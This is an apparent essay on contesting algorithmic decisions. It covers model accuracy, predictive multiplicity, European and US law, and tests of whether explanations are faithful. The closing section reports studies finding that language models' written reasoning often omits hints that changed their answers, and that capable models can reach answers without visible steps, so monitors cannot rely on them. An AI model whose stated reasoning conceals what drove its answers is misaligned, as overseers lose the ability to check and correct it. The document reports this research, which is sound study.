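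A model's accuracy can fall simply because the mix of cases changes. Suppose the bank's model is right about 95 per cent of salaried borrowers and 70 per cent of self-employed ones. If a fifth of the test cases are self-employed, its overall accuracy is 90 per cent. If half of next year's applicants are self-employed, its accuracy drops to 82.5 per cent, well below the interval from the test. The bank could have predicted this fall by measuring each group separately. It couldn't have predicted a fall caused by a recession that made salaried people with the same incomes and debts more likely to default, because the old records contain no information about that change. A test also can't reveal a misleading cue that appears in both the training data and the test data, as the newsgroup postings showed.

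IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, may have been reliable only locally. Durán reports that it had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best judgement. Although this disagreement doesn't prove that the software was wrong, it shows that American results were not enough to settle whether hospitals elsewhere should rely on it.

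Rare events are hard to test for even when the population stays the same. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000, a model that always reports good health is 99.9 per cent accurate. A test on 10,000 patients will include only about ten who have the disease. A model that detects all ten might still miss up to 26 per cent of such patients in future, according to the exact version of the calculation above. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls mistakes that hardly affect the average but do grave harm "statistically insignificant but serious errors". For these errors, the number of relevant cases matters much more than the size of the whole test.

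Sometimes the outcome needed to check a prediction never occurs. A court that keeps a defendant in jail doesn't find out what he would have done if released, just as a bank doesn't find out whether a borrower it refused would have repaid. Acting on a prediction can also prevent what it predicted. If a hospital treats a patient because a model gave her a high risk of dying, and she survives, a useful warning will look like a false alarm in the records.

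### Monitoring, unfamiliar inputs and staged use

Reliabilists can allow for changing conditions. London recommends testing a model on several datasets to find out where it breaks down, and rechecking its accuracy as clinical conditions change. But this monitoring takes time. If the bank learns the outcome of 100 loans a month, the monthly accuracy figure has a margin of error of about six points, so a fall from 90 to 85 per cent could be due to chance. After four months the margin is about three points, small enough to detect the fall. By then the bank has made four months of new decisions with the weaker model, and the loans that revealed the problem may be years old.

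An institution can react sooner by checking whether each new case resembles the ones in its records. If an applicant's income is far outside the range in the training data, the software can pass the file to a loan officer. This check catches unfamiliar inputs but misses changes in how likely applicants with familiar inputs are to repay. After a factory closes, applicants may report the same incomes and debts as before but be much less likely to repay.

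Staged use limits the harm from failures that these checks miss. A hospital might first run a model alongside its doctors without showing them the results, then let doctors see its advice, and only later allow it to handle routine cases alone. The length of each stage matters because a model that makes no errors on 300 independent cases could still be wrong about one case in a hundred. Blackman's 2025 review of the debate about explainability in medicine supports caution about the last stage. It finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations.

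To deal with missing outcomes, the bank could lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it approved 200 applicants who scored 46 and 170 repaid, it would have direct evidence that about 85 per cent of such people repay, with a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, but it would also have to absorb 30 defaults. A court could hardly release a random sample of the defendants it considers most dangerous, so some of the model's predictions about them will probably remain untested.

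### What an average leaves open

People can't tell from a system's record, even an excellent one, whether its decision about them was right. Suppose that 900 of a bank's 1,000 loan applicants would repay and 100 would default. The bank's model refuses 50 people who would default and 50 who would repay, and approves everyone else. It is right about 900 of the 1,000 applicants, an accuracy of 90 per cent, but half of the people it refuses would have repaid.

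A refused applicant would learn more from the error rate among refusals than from the overall accuracy. She would learn still more from the rate among refused people of her age and occupation, although narrower groups contain fewer cases, so their rates are less certain. None of these rates can show whether the bank has mistaken her for someone else or recorded a debt she no longer has. If 1 per cent of files contain a serious error, a test on similar files will include the effect of those errors in its average but won't identify the people affected.

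Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a general right to explanation. That may be a good reason for a legislature to spend its money elsewhere, but it doesn't help the person whose file is wrong. A doctor who prescribes a well-tested drug still asks the patient how she is and can stop the treatment if it harms her. The applicant with the paid-off loan also has evidence about her own case, in the form of a receipt, but it can change the result only if the bank tells her which debts it counted and has someone look at the receipt.

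## The view that contesting depends on evidence and procedure

Many lawyers, designers and philosophers think people can contest a decision when they have evidence, somewhere to present it, and a reviewer who has to respond to it. People already dispute tax bills and parking fines this way, usually without knowing anything about the authority's software. Those who hold this view regard the applicant with the paid-off loan as typical, because she needs someone to act on her receipt more than she needs to understand the model.

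An explanation can help someone find the evidence, but it is only one aid among several. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes five ways a challenge can fail. The person may not know why the decision went against her, which is the problem explanations mainly address. She may know the reason but be unable to check it. She may have evidence but no appeal body to hear it. The appeal body may have no standards for deciding who is right. Or she may win, but nobody corrects the decision.

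### Designing a system that people can challenge

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research from 2016 to 2021 and combines its recommendations into a framework for designers. It defines a contestable system as one that stays open to human intervention throughout its life, including during its design. The framework includes five features that the system itself should offer. The right-hand column applies each to the bank.

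| Feature | What the bank might do |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Run each decision through a second system outside the bank's control, and send disagreements to a person |
| Interactive control | Let staff override a score or add facts about the applicant |
| Explanations | Tell the applicant what counted, why the bank considers the decision a good one, and how to challenge it |
| Requests for human review | Give her a reviewer who can discuss the case with her and change the result |
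| Tools for outside scrutiny | Publish documentation and performance figures for the whole system |

Some of these features depend on record-keeping. To reproduce a refusal months later, the bank must have stored the version of the model, the applicant's data and the rules in force when it made the decision. Alfrink and colleagues also warn that a reviewer who has no authority, or no information beyond what the system supplied, may not protect anyone from its errors. They would let other people represent the applicant. They would also let groups complain together, since an applicant who sees only her own file may not notice that the bank treats all her neighbours the same way.

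The framework also has six practices for the organisations that build and run these systems:

- Before development starts, they assess the likely harm and make contestability a condition for accepting the system.
- They involve the people affected in choosing the data and the model, in the spirit of Hildebrandt's agonistic machine learning.
- During development, they test the system and collect feedback while there is still time to change it.
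- After launch, they monitor results and treat appeals as information about faults.
- They teach staff and decision subjects what the system can and can't do.
- They accept oversight by outsiders, who can inspect confidential models without publishing them.

Alfrink and colleagues present the framework as preliminary. It brings together what researchers have recommended, and nobody has yet shown that adopting all eleven items would lead a bank to correct more of its mistakes.

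### Information that supports a demand

Huang and Grote define contestability much more narrowly, as giving decision subjects information they can use as grounds for demanding that the institution revoke a decision. Such demands include asking it to review, correct or rerun the decision. They would count much of Alfrink's framework, such as impact assessments and monitoring, as part of justifying the system, and justifying the system doesn't settle any one person's complaint. For example, a bank may refuse men and women at the same rate and still have refused a particular woman because of her sex.

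Each account helps to fill a gap in the other. A bank could give applicants every relevant record and then ignore their letters, and Huang and Grote accept that information is only useful where there are suitable legal safeguards. A bank could also follow all six practices and still not tell an applicant the one fact that would win her case.

By Huang and Grote's standards, the receipt for the paid-off loan is enough to trigger a review but not to overturn the decision, because it doesn't show that the correct debt ratio would raise the applicant's score to 50 points. Only the bank can easily work that out, and it would be unfair to make her prove it before the bank reviews her case. How much evidence is enough in either case depends on the law and customs of the field.

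By this measure, counterfactual explanations can be of limited use. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, that may be all he needs to contest the decision. But an employer that supplies only the smallest change that would have got him an interview might tell him to get another year of experience, which is also true. Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were changed. Checking n suspect characteristics means testing 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, even if each has only one alternative value, which comes to 3 for two characteristics and 31 for five.

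A counterfactual can also expose a pattern that holds in general but is wrong for one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and his body tends to hold too much iron. If he knows enough medicine, the counterfactual about his diet gives him good reason to think he is an exception to the pattern.

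For clerical errors, Huang and Grote recommend simply showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct. For other complaints, they would let people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject matter and earlier disputes. The limit is necessary because anyone who asks enough questions may be able to copy the model or infer private facts about other people. Case workers are expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much an institution should have to spend.

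### Why a strange explanation doesn't prove a wrong decision

An applicant can show that a model behaves absurdly without showing that its decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. A decision tree refused someone who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, so something is wrong with the tree. They had let it grow without limit, and it was right in only 68 per cent of test cases, while approving everybody would have been right in 70 per cent. But the refusal may still have been correct, because the tree's mistake may be that it would have approved the larger loan.

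They express their distinction between normatively and epistemically correct decisions in symbols and compare both with the actual decision. Let y be 1 if she would repay and 0 if she wouldn't, p(x) be the true probability of repayment for people with her features x, and τ be the bank's threshold.

- The normatively correct decision is to approve her if y = 1.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if p(x) is above τ.
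- The actual decision is to approve her if p̂(x̃) is above τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is what the bank has on file.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct decision, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker findings. The first is that the model makes a wrong decision about someone similar to the applicant. The second, weaker still, is that it gives a wrong probability for someone similar. Neither gives the bank sufficient reason to reverse its decision about the applicant, since most models make some errors.

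They prove that a clash between common sense and a standard explanation establishes only these weaker findings, even when common sense is right. Their counterexamples use a single feature x, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the true probability of repayment. The threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so above 0.5 it wrongly falls as applicants become more likely to repay.

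| Explanation | Applicant's x | Model's estimate | Decision about the applicant | Error nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refusal, correct | At 0.26 the estimate is 0.52, so the model approves someone it should refuse |
| LIME | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approval, correct | The estimate falls as x rises, although every decision between 0.5 and 0.7 is correct |
| Anchors | 0.55 | 0.90 | Approval, correct | At 0.49 the estimate is 0.98, so the model approves someone it should refuse |

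The applicant at 0.20 can fairly argue that she should get the same treatment as people almost identical to her. But if the bank agreed and fixed its model, it would still refuse her and would also refuse the person at 0.26.

This seems to conflict with Huang and Grote's view that a counterfactual about race may be enough by itself to contest a decision, but the two views concern different kinds of complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues consider only whether a decision meets the institution's own standards of accuracy and risk, and set discrimination aside. Someone who objects to the use of race doesn't have to show that the prediction was wrong.

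### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal by the institution's own standards. One is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models that are equally good overall (a Rashomon set) make different decisions about the same person. Some of the choices developers make when building a model, such as the random numbers used to start training, have no justification. If a different random number would have got the applicant her loan, the bank will struggle to explain why she should bear the consequences.

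They prove that, if the applicant's data are correct,

P(a randomly drawn model is wrong about her) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse).

Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, and 30 approve her while 70 refuse. Only one decision is epistemically correct. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong about her, and if approval is correct, 70 are. So at least 30 of the 100 are wrong, and the estimated lower bound on the chance of error is 0.30.

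The split shows that her result depended on a choice the bank can't defend on grounds of accuracy, and that a fresh draw would have had about a 30 per cent chance of approving her. The proof doesn't show that her refusal has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. That figure is the chance of error for a model drawn at random, before anyone knows which one the bank drew. The bank's model is among the 70 that refuse her. If refusal is correct, the 30 models that approve her make all the errors and the bank's model makes none.

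The estimate also depends on how the bank assembles the set. With 100 models, random variation alone gives the 30 per cent estimate a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Small sets tend to hide disagreement. If half of all possible models would approve her and the bank draws only two, they will agree half the time and the estimated bound will be zero. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the bank to sample models at random from one selection process, without looking at the applicant's features. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) instead includes every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's, so a larger tolerance admits more models that disagree. According to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a finite test set can distort which models seem equally good.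 If all 100 models refuse her, the bound is zero, although they may all have learned the same mistake from the same bad data.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) uses a related measure, self-consistency, which is the probability that two randomly drawn models make the same prediction about a person. For the loan applicant this is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, not much higher than the 0.5 of a coin toss. The paper notes that a complete list of equally good models is generally impossible to compute, and that changes in the training data can also produce different predictions.

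A split among the models probably shouldn't be enough to overturn a refusal. Models disagree most about people near the threshold, so a bank that approved everyone with 30 favourable models out of 100 would effectively lower its threshold. It would also ignore the people just above the line, whose approvals are equally fragile but who never complain. If the bank instead followed the majority of its 100 models, it would refuse this applicant almost every time it repeated the exercise. That would make the result less arbitrary, but it wouldn't make anyone surer that she would default.

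A split is more convincing as a reason for review. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* recommends passing medical cases with unstable predictions to a person. It also reports the view of the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't wrong in itself, unless some other right requires consistency. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) presents a stronger objection to cases like the loan, where one model denies credit that an equally accurate one would grant, because the inconsistency weakens trust and makes the decision harder to contest. Where an officer makes the final decision, the disagreement may not affect the outcome. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which describes a field experiment in college admissions, notes that researchers have rarely tested whether it does.

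### Wrong records

Incorrect data are a second ground for reversal, and the easiest to use. Suppose the bank recorded the applicant's debt ratio as 20 when it was really 8. Her score should have been

40 + 20 − 3.2 − 6 = 50.8,

which is enough for the loan. Any true ratio up to 10 would reverse the refusal. With a true ratio of 12 she would score 49.2, so she would have found a real error and still not get the loan.

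Freiesleben and colleagues show that if the model is right and correcting the data changes its decision, the original decision was epistemically incorrect. The bank can reject this conclusion only by doubting its own model. To make this argument, the applicant needs to know what data the bank has on file and be able to try a few other values, but she doesn't need to see the formula.

An applicant who makes this argument accepts the model and disputes the data, which is the reverse of the argument from multiplicity. She can make both arguments as alternatives, but they are in tension. If 30 in 100 equally good models disagreed about her at 46 points, a fair number will probably disagree about her at 50.8 as well. The bank should still approve her, since it uses the same model to approve everyone else.

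### Evidence the model never used

The third ground is overruling evidence, Freiesleben and colleagues' term for facts outside the model's features that would change the decision if the institution considered them. If software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The loan applicant might produce six years of rent receipts. Both can accept that the system handled its own data correctly. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap defended in 1947. It requires people to base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

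Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using more evidence can't increase the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, as long as the probabilities are right. The proof works for a threshold of one half but fails for some others. Suppose 200 applicants each have a 92 per cent chance of repaying. The bank, whose threshold is 0.9, approves them all and is wrong about the 16 who default. It then learns from rent records that 100 of them have a 96 per cent chance and the other 100 an 88 per cent chance. Now it approves only the safer group, of whom 4 default. It refuses the rest, of whom 88 would have repaid, so its wrong decisions rise from 16 to 92.

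The bank is still better off by its own standards, because it counts a default as nine times as bad as losing a good customer. Its weighted losses fall from 16 × 9 = 144 to 4 × 9 + 88 = 124. Extra evidence therefore helps an institution pursue its aims, but it doesn't always reduce the number of people wrongly refused.

In an individual appeal, the applicant chooses what to submit and will leave out the months when she paid late. The bank also has no tested figure for how much six years of receipts should raise its estimate of her chance of repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that she often has to negotiate with the bank and persuade it that her evidence matters enough. They think the bank should listen most carefully when its model predicts poorly or is uncertain about her. Negotiation tends to favour people with time, confidence and a lawyer in the family, as Kyle Behm had,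 so help from case workers may matter most here.

### What European law provides

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains much of what supporters of this position call for. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of the data an organisation holds about them and, if the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 16 lets them correct inaccurate data.

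Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is contract or consent, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. The article doesn't specify what the human reviewer has to consider or when they have to reverse the decision.

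The word "solely" appears to exclude most lending, because a bank employee often signs the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. A lender had turned down an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA what the score was based on. SCHUFA described its method in general terms and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could refuse to explain because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

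In February 2025, the Court considered what an explanation must contain, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because the agency's automated check rated the customer as a poor risk. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. The agency would not meet this requirement by supplying a complex formula, but it might by explaining how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it has to show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

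The Court therefore accepts something close to a counterfactual explanation, which Freiesleben and colleagues say can't prove that a refusal was wrong. But the applicant with the wrong debt ratio can use the explanation to learn that debts mattered. She can then use Article 15 to see the recorded figure, Article 16 to correct it and, where Article 22 applies, her right to contest to ask for a new decision. Freiesleben and colleagues think the right to express a point of view also supports letting people submit overruling evidence. Their case for a right to know about disagreement between models is weaker. It relies largely on Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors, and neither ruling recognises such a right.

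Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, even if a person made the final decision with an AI system's help. Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. Article 86 creates no right to a review, so anyone who wants the decision changed has to rely on other law.

It is unclear whether people can already use Article 86. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed these rules in the summer of 2026 because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, according to the preamble to the European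 Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. A bank could therefore argue that it has no duty under Article 86 until December 2027.

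### Loomis and the Houston teachers

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. People who challenge a government's use of software often rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedures before the state takes away someone's liberty or property.

Eric Loomis made this argument in Wisconsin. Prosecutors had charged him in connection with a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge referred to them and sent him to prison for six years. Loomis objected that he couldn't test the scores' accuracy because the formula was a trade secret, and that the scores relied on group data and took account of his sex.

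In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records used in the assessment, and that the judge would have passed the same sentence without it. The court also ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that reports containing the scores must warn, among other things, that the method is secret and that the scores are based on group data.

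The court's first reason is incomplete because, as Rudin's criticism of COMPAS implies, finding a wrong answer doesn't show that it affected the score. If Loomis could have run corrected answers through the software, as Freiesleben and colleagues propose, he could have found out whether it did without learning the formula.

A group of teachers in Houston, Texas, had more success with their challenge the following year. Their school district rated them with software called EVAAS, which estimates how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results, and used low ratings as grounds for ending contracts. The company that owned the software kept the method secret even from the district, which had never checked the scores independently. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with more access than any teacher would normally get. The district had also told teachers that it could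 not correct one person's score, because rerunning the analysis might change everyone else's.

The federal court threw out several of the teachers' claims but allowed the one about fair procedure to go to trial. It found that they had no meaningful way to ensure the district had calculated their scores correctly, and so risked losing their jobs by mistake. The court did not order the company to reveal its method. It suggested that if a secret method is incompatible with due process, the district should drop the policy and the company can keep its secret. The parties settled in 2017, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores they could not verify.

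The Houston decision supports the procedural view more clearly than Loomis does, because the judge focused on whether teachers could verify a score, not whether they could understand the statistics. But it is one trial court's ruling, made before a full trial, and it concerned people whose jobs the Constitution protects as a form of property. A private bank's customers could not have brought the same claim.

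### How access to evidence relates to winning

Stewart looked for a wider pattern in 168 disputes about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, mostly in courts and before regulators. Stewart counted a case as a win if it led to a judgment, an order or formal finding against the institution, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Claimants' access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
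| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the resolved cases, claimants with some access won 101 of 109 (93 per cent), while those with none won 1 of 11 (9 per cent). One of the winners, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, obtained 365,000 dollars from the tutoring company iTutorGroup after examining results across many applicants and finding that the company's hiring software screened out older people.

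Stewart doesn't claim that access caused the wins, and the data couldn't show it, because lawyers choose strong cases and strong cases attract the resources that help to obtain evidence. The way cases were coded also creates part of the link between access and winning. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable allegation and no access if they could only allege bias in general, so well-developed cases were more likely to be coded as having access. One person did all the coding, and only 11 cases without access had reached an outcome.

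The six defeats with full access were all cases against online platforms. In each, the court applied Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from much liability for what their users post. The claimants had all the evidence they could want about the algorithm, but no legal claim for it to support.

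## Do explanations report what the model did?

Some claimants get enough access to test a system themselves, but most people, including many of the officers who review a system's output, see only an explanation of that output. If the bank tells the loan applicant that her debts counted against her, she will check only her debt records. If her postcode actually caused the refusal, her appeal will address the wrong issue.

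An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the output, and plausible if readers find it sensible. LIME showed that a newsgroup model relied on the word "Posting". That explanation was faithful but implausible, which made it useful. An explanation can also be plausible but unfaithful, and a reviewer who has only the explanation cannot tell.

Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed inputs. An explanation that ranks the features or gives each a share of the result is harder to check. When features interact, no single run of the model shows whether, for example, the postcode "contributed" three points to a score, so researchers have had to invent tests for such explanations.

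### How researchers test faithfulness

One way to test an explanation method is to replace the weights in the bank's formula with random numbers and run the method again. If the method gives the same explanation of the refusal as before, that explanation can't have depended on the weights.

Another test is to remove the features listed in the explanation. If they mattered, removing them should change the output more than removing the same number of features at random. Deciding what counts as removal is difficult. For the applicant with 46 points, the tester could set a feature to zero or to the average among the bank's applicants.

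| Feature removed | Change in score if set to zero | Change in score if set to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −20 | +2.5 |
| Debt ratio | +8 | +2 |
| Default rate in postcode | +6 | +3 |

An explanation that names the postcode as the main factor passes the test when the test uses averages but fails when it uses zeros. The same problem arises with photographs, because a network may react to the grey patch covering part of a picture as well as to the loss of what it hides.

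Researchers can test an explanation method by planting a known cause in the training data. They build the data so that only one cue predicts the right label, confirm that the model has learned it, and check whether the explanation names that cue. This lets them compare the explanation with the correct one, which almost nobody knows for a model in use. However, a method that finds an obvious planted cue may still miss the subtler patterns in a real model.

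### Sanity checks on image explanations

The best-known use of randomisation is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a neural network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods modify the gradient to produce a cleaner map. Guided Backpropagation, for example, discards negative values as it works back through the network.

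Adebayo and colleagues took trained networks, including one that recognises objects in photographs, and replaced the learned weights with random ones. They did this layer by layer, starting at the output, until every layer was random. At each stage they made new saliency maps and measured how closely these matched the originals.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed |
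| GradCAM | Map changed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map stayed the same |
| Guided GradCAM | Map stayed the same |
| Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input | Positive and negative values were soon scrambled, but the picture looked similar |

In the last row, a measure that took account of signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. These methods multiply the gradient by the image or something close to it, so the image remains visible in the explanation regardless of what the network has learned.

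In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, because they had learned nothing about what the images show. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit. The researchers compare shuffling the labels to randomly assigning diagnoses to CT scans. If the explanations stay the same, they can't have revealed anything about how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

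Some of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. A doctor who saw a tumour outlined might think the network had found it, even though the method would also have outlined it for a network that had learned nothing.

Later researchers qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that randomising the weights changed the maps from every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the weight test depends on the task. If each photograph contains one object, a good map of a trained network and a meaningless map of a random one may both highlight that object. The paper therefore used images containing both a digit and a shape, and trained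 one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so a faithful map should highlight a different object for each network. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed this test, so the original verdict against Guided Backpropagation was too general.

The tests are still worth running, because a method that gives the same map whatever the network has learned is useless for finding the network's faults. Passing is much less informative than failing, because it shows only that the map depends on the model somehow. The reviewer still needs to know whether it depends on the model in the right way.

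### When explanation methods disagree

Two methods can give different accounts of the same decision, which does not necessarily mean that either is false. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists, 84 per cent of whom said they met such disagreements in their daily work. From the interviews they developed measures of agreement, such as the proportion of top features that two explanations share, and whether those features have the same order and sign. They then compared six common methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners had no principled way to choose between them.

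Disagreement doesn't prove an error, as the differing but true explanations of the loan refusal showed, even when it is large on these measures. The applicant's Shapley values are −3 for her postcode, −2.5 for her income and −2 for her debts. Suppose the bank's software also multiplies each LIME weight by that feature's typical spread (10, 8 and 1 in the earlier example). The results are +5 for income, −3.2 for debts and −1 for the postcode. The two lists share one of their top two features, agree on none of the positions and give income opposite signs. The signs differ because the Shapley value reflects how her below-average income lowered her score relative to other people's, while the LIME weight reflects that earning more would raise it.

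With an opaque model, nobody can check the formula to see that the two explanations are compatible. A loan officer who gets both may pick the one that fits their first impression of the applicant.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. During training, the developer penalises disagreement between methods as well as wrong predictions, and chooses how much weight to give each. This could spare the officer from having to choose between conflicting explanations. But agreement is a poor test of faithfulness, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

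### What the impossibility theorems assume

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some explanation methods can do no better than random guessing at revealing how a model behaves. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for a comparison baseline. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution in that model is the sum of its contributions in the other two. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

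The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, and the class of neural networks is easily rich enough. To see why this matters, suppose two opaque models score people by income alone, and a bank compares an applicant who earns 60,000 euros with an average one who earns 40,000.

| Income (thousand euros) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (average applicant) | 50 | 50 |
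| 50 | 45 | 30 |
| 60 (this applicant) | 40 | 40 |
| 64 | 38 | 44 |
| Contribution of income | −10 | −10 |

Completeness requires the contribution to be −10 in both models, because that is the gap between the two applicants' scores. But a pay rise would hurt this applicant under Model A and help her under Model B. Someone who sees only the −10 has to make the same prediction about a pay rise for both models, and will be wrong about one of them. If the model had to be a straight line, like the bank's formula, the contribution would be enough to work out the effect of a pay rise. Her income would have lowered her score by 10 points over a difference of 20,000 euros, or half a point per thousand.

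The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they fail on the models that institutions use. Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and testing the model for it directly. The bank can find out whether a pay rise would help by entering an income of 64,000 euros and reading the score. Repeated runs like this can outperform elaborate explanation methods for many practical purposes. Huang and Grote's proposal that people test their own "what if" questions on a model rests on the same idea, and the theorem does not apply to it.

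*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. Suppose two equally accurate loan models use income and monthly rent, which are closely correlated, but one relies mainly on income and the other mainly on rent. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and rent first for the other, but a stable ranking must give both models the same order. The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer. It applies to any type of model, provided that equally good models with opposite rankings exist.

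The imbalance in the ranking depends on the learning method. For boosted trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the credit given to two features with correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is about 5.3, so one of two nearly interchangeable features could get about five times as much credit as the other. The formula needs a correction factor to match measured results.

The paper's remedy is to combine explanations from many models, which would give income and rent similar credit. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features carry information about default. It suits the applicant less well, because the bank used one particular model to refuse her, and an average over a hundred others may misdescribe it. To contest the decision, she needs an explanation that is faithful to the bank's own model, even if retraining that model would have produced a different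 explanation.

### Language models that give their own reasons

People can ask a language model, which generates text by predicting what comes next, to state its reasons. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before answering, known as a chain of thought. An official who used such a model to assess benefit claims could easily get a page of fluent reasons with every recommendation. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, these steps can affect the answer, because the model uses the text it has already written to generate the rest. But the steps may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

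In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at the cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, but the test still shows that an overseer can't treat a factor's absence from the written reasons as evidence that it had no influence.

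Written steps are most informative when a model can't solve the problem without them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how difficult a problem models can solve without writing out any steps. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model it had tested. Many decisions about loans or benefits involve less reasoning than that, so a capable model could probably reach them without relying on the reasons it writes down.

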